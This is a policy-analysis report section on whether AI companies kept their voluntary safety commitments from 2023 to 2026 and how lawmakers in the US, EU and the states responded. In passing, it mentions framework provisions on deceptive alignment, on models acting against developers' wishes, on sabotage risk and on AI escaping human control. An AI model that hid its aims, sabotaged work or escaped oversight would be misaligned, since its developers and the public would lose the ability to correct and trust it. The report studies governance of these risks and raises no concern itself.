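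Unlike the promises in the environmental cases, an AI company's safety promise may alert people to a danger they hadn't heard of. Shoppers had heard of plastic waste before Coca-Cola promised to reduce it, but many people may first learn that an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon when a company promises to check for this. Kim and colleagues list the perceived seriousness of a problem among the ways voluntary efforts could change support for regulation. AI companies' promises, especially those about catastrophes, could therefore plausibly increase that support, an effect known as crowding in.

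Judging from this evidence, a typical safety announcement probably changes the American public's support for regulating AI by a few points at most, and the change could go either way. There is little evidence that voluntary commitments would turn the general public against regulation. There is more reason to worry about activists and officials, because environmental pledges had their largest effects on people who already wanted laws, and because companies can make their safety claims directly to legislators. Kim and colleagues say that their studies reveal little about whether voluntary efforts make firms more credible when they lobby regulators. The closest evidence on that question still comes from samples of officials in 2015 and 2016, mostly local politicians who were asked about fish, cars and plastic.

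## Were the promises kept? Checks on the companies, 2024 to 2026

Most of what outsiders know about whether AI companies kept their promises comes from documents the companies publish and from people who have left.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The most detailed check, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, covers the eight White House commitments. Four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the commitments into 30 indicators, each copied word for word from the text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if it had published enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

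One indicator is based on a promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse. A company passed if it named such a team and published evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Google and Inflection passed because their teams help assess models before launch and can block malicious users. The other 14 companies failed, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

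| Company | Indicators satisfied |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Palantir | 37% or 47% |
| Scale AI | 37% or 40% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53%. Palantir and Scale AI have two figures because the paper's text and its detailed table differ. The text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored nothing for protecting model weights, while the table shows it with full marks. The same discrepancy explains why the paper reports two averages for that commitment, which scored lowest of the eight on either figure.

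| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-made sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The high score for labelling is misleading because half of the companies don't make models that produce sound or images and got the points by default. Without that commitment, the overall average falls to 47%. All 16 companies had described what their models can do, which also helps sell the models, but only seven had published evidence of red-teaming by their own staff and only five had reported safety evaluations.

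Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately before the whole group settled disagreements. Their first scores matched in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6%. If both had handed out points at random, at the overall rate of about 53%, they would still have matched about half the time. A common way to correct for this is

(0.756 − 0.502)/(1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is a moderate result, and the researchers put much of the disagreement down to the vague wording of the commitments. One indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic amounts to a single yes-or-no judgement. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is 21 indicators, which no plausible amount of disagreement could explain.

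The study's main limitation is that it scored companies only on material they had published themselves by the end of 2024. A zero may therefore mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a security team has good reasons not to describe how it guards model weights.

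Because the researchers excluded leaks and journalism, a company can also score better than it deserves. OpenAI came first for a period in which, according to Fortune's sources, it had failed to give its safety team the computing power it promised. That pledge was not one of the eight, so it would not have counted anyway. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

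The scores also don't show that the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, but the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better from the start.

### Grades from outside the industry

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, draws on a wider range of evidence, including news reports, research papers and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A+ to F, using 37 indicators in six areas. The survey can reveal facts that a company hasn't published. Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies answered it for the first time for the previous edition.

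The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so it isn't neutral. Comparing its grades with those of other organisations is one way to test them. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how companies manage risk, published percentage scores in July 2025 that put no company above "weak", TIME reported.

| | White House commitments, end of 2024 | SaferAI, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, overall, July 2026 | AI Safety Index, safety frameworks |
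|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 35% | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | 22% | D+ | C− |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in every column. Their marks are higher in some ratings than in others, mainly because the ratings measure different things. A company can get 83% for documenting what it does and a C for whether that is enough. The index's lowest marks are for "existential safety", meaning preparation for AI that could escape human control. Anthropic and OpenAI share the top grade in that category, a D+.

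Standards fall quickly below the leaders, and xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed overall. Of the eight companies the institute had also graded in winter 2025, four received lower grades (OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and China's Z.ai) and only Meta received a higher one.

METR compares safety frameworks without grading them, but its list of published frameworks offers a rough check on the Seoul agreement. The 16 companies that signed in May 2024 promised to publish a framework by the French summit of early 2025. A later edition of the list has 12 frameworks, 10 of them from those companies. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) are missing. Some of them may have published something that METR did not count as a framework, but the list suggests that as many as six of the 16 did not keep their promise.

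Agreement between the ratings is weaker evidence than it looks because they all rely heavily on the same company documents. If a company ran a test badly and then described it in those documents, every rater could be misled in the same direction. The index's scores also don't certify how safely any particular model behaves in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

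### OpenAI's board and its former employees

Some of the most revealing evidence came from conflicts inside OpenAI. The company had long presented its non-profit board as a safeguard against commercial pressure. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who voted to remove him lost their seats.

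The dispute touched on the credibility of safety claims. Helen Toner, one of those three, had co-written CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, which compared some of OpenAI's conduct unfavourably with Anthropic's. The New York Times reported that Altman had complained to her about it. But a law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concern about product safety. The crisis is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI was cutting corners on safety. It more strongly suggests that the board could not easily overrule management.

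Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved their Superalignment team. The public learned that the team had not received the computing power it was promised only because insiders talked. That same week, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox why so few former employees spoke out. OpenAI had asked people who left to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and promised to fix the paperwork. The company then released former employees from the agreements.

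These contracts weaken the evidence for OpenAI's earlier safety claims, because silence from former staff can no longer be taken as support for them. In an open letter that June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies not to enforce such terms against people who raise concerns about risk. Anthropic now promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that no such clause will stop staff from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clause exists.

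More people left OpenAI later in 2024. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for advanced AI, resigned in October and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for it. OpenAI disbanded his team too. People leave companies for many reasons, and some went to competitors (Leike joined Anthropic within weeks), so the number of departures is weak evidence by itself. Specific statements that others can check, such as Leike's statement about computing power, deserve more weight.

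### Late and missing safety reports

The White House commitments included a promise to publish a safety report on each significant new model. Google, a signatory, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as what it called an experimental version, and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. OpenAI, also a signatory, released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, launched Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

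OpenAI could defend its decision because the commitments, as worded, applied only to models more powerful than the existing frontier. But the company decides for itself whether a model meets that description. A late report is also much less useful, because people start using a model on the day it comes out.

In October 2024, Anthropic reported some lapses. One round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which could make it look less capable than it was. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. Outsiders would probably not have noticed the lapses, so the admission is modest evidence of the company's honesty, although Anthropic made it in the same announcement in which it relaxed the rules.

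### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework with a version that no longer tracks persuasion. The old version tracked it as one of four dangerous abilities, with a "critical" level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through its terms of service, restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and watch for violations after release.

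OpenAI's reason was that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi was unconvinced, and thought that OpenAI still had a responsibility even though society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion. Of the abilities OpenAI had tracked, persuasion was also the closest to the public's worries about false information.

The second change, according to Fortune, was that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high" risk model with suitable safeguards, after previously saying it would not release a model above "medium" risk. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the rating after safeguards. A model that was "high" risk without safeguards could already have been released if they brought it down to "medium". Under the new version, OpenAI assesses more directly whether the safeguards are sufficient.

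The more important addition allows OpenAI to loosen its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

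One reviewer, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to models that might act against OpenAI's wishes while in use inside the company. But the reviewer concluded that the new text "isn't much of a commitment" because it didn't say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

A year after dropping manipulation from its voluntary rules, OpenAI took the subject up again in a document written for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published the separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The contents of the framework list "harmful manipulation" beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. This isn't quite the same as the old persuasion category, but it covers similar ground.

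Google DeepMind mostly added to its framework, which had the fewest commitments to remove. The second version (Google DeepMind, 2025) covered deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with those of its developers. The third, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework. It also described in more detail how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind said it had sharpened its definitions so that the strictest rules would apply to the most serious threats.

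*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version, added "tracked capability levels", which prompt an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. It also set a higher security standard for models that people could misuse, requiring protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. It is more demanding than the tentative first version of 2024. However, since the second version, Google DeepMind has said that its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

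### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

The firmest promise of 2023 was Anthropic's commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. In a footnote to that first policy, the company wrote that, except in an extreme emergency, it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did.

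Anthropic loosened the policy in stages:

- **October 2024.** The company extended the longest gap between tests from three months to six, and dropped the sixfold safety margin meant to stop a model from becoming dangerous between two tests. Anthropic said that the science could not support so precise a figure. It also widened the emergency exception. Under the new wording it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones.
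- **March 2025.** Anthropic gave up its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It said that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels.
- **May 2025.** The company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its level 3 security had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters. Anthropic put level 3 safeguards into use for the first time that same month.

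After these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026, dropped that wording.

| | First policy, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause training or delay release | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
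| Competitors' risks | No excuse for Anthropic's own | May count in a decision to go ahead, if the board and trust approve |
| Strictest future safeguards | Required of Anthropic | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Public account of risk | Reports on individual models | An overall Risk Report every three to six months |
| Plans for better safeguards | Binding requirements for the next level | A published roadmap of non-binding goals |

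In the first situation, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and it promises to delay until its own are at least as good.

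Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all close to building such a model. If both competitors are careful, Anthropic has to match them before continuing. If either is careless, the promise to delay doesn't apply, however careful the other is. So the policy no longer requires a pause in a close race with a reckless competitor, the case that worries many people most. Anthropic would still have to keep its existing protections and explain publicly why it was going ahead.

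Anthropic argues that stopping alone in that case would make matters worse, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

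Both promises to delay also depend on the definition of "highly capable". In version 3.0 it meant a model that could achieve two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. The previous policy had a lower threshold, for a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, the company had to argue that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing aims of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its newest model hadn't reached that threshold but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Two weeks later the new policy removed the threshold. Anthropic had, however, already published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, before the rule required one.

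Later versions tightened the policy in some ways and loosened it in others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. It also made clear that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company "would strongly consider pausing", which leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

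In July Anthropic also narrowed its definition of a highly capable model. If AI tools double the pace of research while other obstacles halve it, overall progress stays the same. Under the July wording, the model has then not crossed the threshold, even though progress would have been half as fast without the AI tools. Anthropic said the threshold was meant to catch a dramatic acceleration. The same update also reduced the number of staff entitled to see the full Risk Reports, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic had earlier cited this wide readership as a check on what it removed from the public versions.

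Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to pause while careless competitors moved ahead. It said in February that this situation, which it feared, had not yet arisen. OpenAI, by contrast, apparently broke its pledge of computing power.

### Early guesses and movable promises

The companies have a good argument that the first frameworks were guesses. When Anthropic wrote its policy in 2023, its models were essentially chatbots, and it expected tests to show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The trial's results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

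Some of the early rules were also impossible for any one company to meet alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A strict rule can distort the tests it depends on, because staff have a reason not to find a danger if finding it means halting an expensive project.

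The first policy had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests because level 3 required them. It also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own.

Critics reply that a promise reassures people but binds no one if the company that made it can rewrite it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credited the company for the filters and for its influence on others, but complained that requirements had changed "when inconvenient" and that it was "basically giving up on hard commitments". Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, which the reviewers called "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities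 grow* (2026) warns that voluntary safety rules have begun to erode before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

Williams and Freund are more sympathetic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research centre GovAI. They disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred honesty about this to a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they noted that many people had understood the promise as binding and that Anthropic had failed to correct them, even though the exception for competitors had been in the policy since 2024.

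The argument that the early rules were guesses justifies some of the revisions much better than others. Anthropic learned from experience that its tests were ambiguous and its safety margin was too precise, and it would have been foolish to keep rules it knew to be wrong. But it had already foreseen competition in 2023, and had told readers that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would do no good, but its promise to pause was a valuable signal because keeping it would have hurt the company when others raced ahead. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, but a delay would hurt it much less in those.

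Anthropic could have replaced the pause with smaller promises that didn't depend on competitors. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Such promises would be relatively easy to keep, and outsiders could check them within a year if Anthropic published the figures and the board's decisions.

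## How lawmakers responded to company assurances, 2023 to summer 2026

While companies were rewriting their safety frameworks, legislators in Washington, Brussels and the American states were deciding what to require of them. Voluntary commitments may take the place of law if legislators conclude that the industry is managing the risks and that they can wait. They may also become a model for law, because they show legislators a rule that companies have already said they can follow. Hearing records, official letters and veto messages show which of these arguments officials used, but not always which one persuaded them.

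### Altman asks the Senate for rules

Sam Altman told a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 that OpenAI had spent over six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, and that it engages outside experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits" of every new system, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the hearing. He then said that government intervention would be critical as models grew more powerful, and suggested that the United States might combine licensing with testing requirements for models above a certain level of ability.

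Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, called the occasion historic because he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He contrasted this with the early internet, when Congress shielded online platforms from liability to give them room to grow, and said he wasn't sure he was happy with the outcome. But he doubted that Congress could respond quickly or with enough expertise.

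Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, said the AI industry didn't have to wait for Congress, and he hoped it would act voluntarily, as he thought social media companies had failed to do. He also wanted a law requiring companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and let in independent researchers. Gary Marcus, a scientist who testified alongside Altman, said the big companies' preferred plan "boils down to 'Trust us,'" and warned the senators against relying on promises at all.

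That September Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed an independent body to license advanced models, much as Altman had suggested. Altman's account of OpenAI's testing evidently hadn't persuaded the two senators that a law was unnecessary. Congress did not pass their proposal, even though Altman had asked for a law.

### OpenAI's message in Brussels

OpenAI had made a different case in Europe. In September 2022, while the EU was drafting its AI Act, the company sent European officials a seven-page white paper, which Perrigo (2023) later published in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The draft act placed strict duties, such as human oversight, on "high risk" systems, and OpenAI did not want its general-purpose models to fall into that class by default. It described its safeguards at length, including a ban on generating images of specific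 people, and called its approach "industry-leading". It then objected to an amendment that could have made its models high risk if they produced text or images that people might mistake for human work.

OpenAI was offering its own precautions as grounds for lighter rules. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summed up the message as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but resisted proposals to make them the legal minimum.

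The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and set a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", the large systems behind products like ChatGPT. It is hard to tell how much OpenAI's account of its safeguards contributed. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for a similar result on different grounds, arguing that the burden should fall on whoever puts a general system to a risky use. IBM's witness made much the same case to the Senate. A European Commission source told Perrigo that at OpenAI's first meeting in Brussels, in June 2022, the company's staff said they were doing all they could about the risks but did not say that this entitled them to lighter regulation.

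The timing weakens the charge of hypocrisy a little. OpenAI wrote the white paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's testimony, and it told TIME that the Act had changed substantially since then. Still, in May 2023 Altman told reporters in London that he had many criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply. He soon withdrew the threat.

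In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of legal requirements for foundation models in the EU's AI Act, partly to protect European developers. But the final Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

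### From White House promises to an executive order

The White House had presented the July 2023 commitments as a stopgap until regulation arrived. President Biden took a first step toward regulation on 30 October with an executive order on AI. He invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence, to make developers give the government the red-teaming results for their most powerful models. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that probably no model then in use had exceeded.

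One voluntary practice therefore became a legal duty within about three months, while most of the other commitments stayed voluntary. That duty came from an executive order, which was easy to undo, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Congress did not pass the law that the commitments were supposed to lead to, even though the number of AI-related bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures and attributes the lack of legislation to a lack of consensus. The delay does not show that company promises replaced law, because Congress had been just as slow on other technology. At the May 2023 hearing, Durbin said that the abuse of children on social media had gone without attention for almost two decades, and Marsha Blackburn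 pointed out that the country still had no federal rules on online privacy.

### What the companies told California

California came close to passing a much stricter law. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of powerful models and the firms that supply their computing power to adopt safeguards against critical harm, according to a digest by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024). It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train.

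The State Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 in August 2024. Senator Scott Wiener said in his office's announcement, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, that the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". He could therefore cite the companies' own promises in response to anyone who called the bill unworkable.

In a letter to Wiener opposing SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) cited voluntary commitments as part of its case against a binding law. Its main arguments were that Washington should handle national security risks, that a "patchwork of state laws" would hold back innovation, and that clear federal rules would help the country stay ahead of China. It also listed existing federal efforts, including the White House commitments, which it said had "reinforced our existing practices". (OpenAI wrote in the letter that it had signed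 on to Biden's executive order, but companies don't sign executive orders. The commitments came three months before the order.) OpenAI also endorsed three bills in Congress, but these dealt with research, education and support for a federal safety institute, and would not have imposed duties like those in SB 1047.

In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) argued from its own experience that large developers could live with a legal duty to have a safety plan, but that the state shouldn't dictate what the plan contains. It reported that it had applied its Responsible Scaling Policy to two major product launches and found the burden reasonable. But it said the first launch had exposed "many ambiguities" in the policy, even though senior staff had spent months drafting it. Anthropic also wrote that the private sector lacked adequate incentives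 to manage catastrophic risks.

Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's amendments and dropped a proposed new agency. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. Part of its reasoning resembled criticism of safetywashing. It said that many companies had detailed safety plans, but the public and lawmakers had "no way to verify adherence to these plans", and nothing prevented a company from making misleading statements about them.

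Google and Meta were less accommodating. Both sent Wiener letters of concern, ThePrint reported, and Meta said the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development.

### The veto

Some of the bill's most prominent opponents were from Wiener's own party, the Democrats. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' science committee, wrote to him on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She called the science of AI safety immature and said that the bill neglected demonstrable harms such as discrimination and misinformation. She also feared that developers would stop sharing their models openly and that companies would leave the state. She did not suggest that the companies' own safeguards made a law unnecessary. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress had urged Newsom to veto the bill.

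California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, so the law "could give the public a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, and he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. But he rejected waiting for a catastrophe, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted".

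Newsom did not mention the companies' voluntary commitments in his veto message. He worried that a law might give false reassurance. He may have had reasons that he left out of this public justification, and his remark that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies may hint at one. Still, the public record of the veto is poor evidence that company promises persuaded him to wait. Senator Scott Wiener called the large companies' commitments "admirable" in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, but said that such promises "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

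### Company practice becomes a legal duty

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. Its central clause requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The legislature noted in the act's findings that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail.

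The law also resembles what Anthropic had asked for 14 months earlier.

| | SB 1047, July 2024 version | What Anthropic asked for | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must meet a legal standard and consider state guidance | Published, with contents left to the company | Published, with a list of topics to cover but the substance left to the company |
| Penalties before any harm | Possible if the plan falls short | Only for missing, neglected or misrepresented plans, or imminent catastrophe | For missing, neglected or misrepresented plans, and unreported incidents |
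| New state agency | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

This similarity doesn't show that Anthropic dictated the law. An expert group that Newsom convened after the veto also recommended transparency, and legislators who have just lost a strict bill often return with a milder one. SB 53 also omits the part of the proposal that Anthropic called its core, which would have cost companies the most if something went wrong. Under that provision, a developer would have shared liability for a catastrophe that flaws in its plan had contributed to. The law instead requires companies to do in public what the best of them were already doing.

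New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required large developers to "implement a written safety and security protocol" before deploying a frontier model and banned them from deploying one that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the act much closer to California's law. The signed version kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had said was more likely to distract staff than to help.

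The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Its safety chapter commits signatories to "adopting a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework". Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act's duties apply to companies whether they sign or not. The code gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. As in the Seoul commitments, signatories also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they set themselves. The American laws left out this condition.

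In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which went beyond what most companies had volunteered to do. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener calls it the first American law to require third-party safety auditors.

Legally requiring a company to follow its own framework makes it riskier for the company to break the rules, but doesn't stop it from changing them. California's SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which the law did not prohibit.

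### Overriding the states

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz and his allies in the Trump administration pushed for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of the Republicans' budget bill. Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025) describes the ban as industry-backed. The proposal included no federal safety rules to replace state ones, so companies' voluntary frameworks would have been among the main safeguards left in the United States, whether or not anyone trusted them.

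The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban after 17 Republican governors publicly opposed it, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. The margin exaggerates the strength of the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the ban had no chance of passing.

Supporters of a ban tried again that autumn to pass one through the annual defence bill, but failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House then asked Congress in March 2026 for a national framework that would override those laws, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, opposed a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan,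 saying that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gives nothing in return. To put pressure on the sponsors, the group polled likely voters in their districts.

By late July 2026, Senate Republicans and Trump were discussing a larger package that would also protect children online. *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) counted only 33 days left that year on which both chambers were due to work.

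OpenAI's declared spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments. The group favours light national rules over state ones, and its first target was Alex Bores, the assemblyman behind the RAISE Act. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards.

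Leading the Future was formed after the veto of SB 1047 and after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, so it could not have affected either decision. It could have influenced Hochul's amendments, and its campaign against Bores was a warning to legislators elsewhere. Such spending puts pressure on politicians who want to be re-elected, whether or not they believe a company's safety claims.

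### Surveys of officials and their staff

Researchers have asked policymakers about AI several times, but mostly about risks and rules rather than companies' promises. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 local elected officials in the United States in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. That 18-point rise is well outside the margin of error for the change, about 5.7 points. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

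The survey's second wave coincided with Altman's testimony and the extinction statement but ended before the White House announced the first commitments. It is therefore a useful baseline for officials' attitudes, though no repeat survey shows whether those attitudes later changed. In the same survey, 52% of officials said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they did. Officials who feel uninformed may rely more on what companies tell them.

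For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed all 7,355 state legislators, starting in December 2021, and got answers from 129 offices. Respondents chose between formal regulation, looser government oversight and self-regulation by industry. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal regulation, 33% looser oversight and none self-regulation. Among Republicans, 38% chose formal regulation, 53% looser oversight and 8% (about seven people) self-regulation.

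Even before ChatGPT, very few legislators in this sample wanted to leave AI to the companies. However, Republicans ranked private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did as a source worth listening to, so they might be more receptive to a company's account of its safeguards. The response rate was about 2%, so these results are suggestive at best.

One of their case studies also shows how a weak law can give companies cover, as critics fear promises do. In 2019 Illinois required employers to tell job applicants if AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. The bill passed with bipartisan support, but Flowers, a Democratic representative, argued that notification alone might give employers cover to use the systems without dealing with racial discrimination. The same objection could apply to laws that mainly require AI developers to publish their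 plans.

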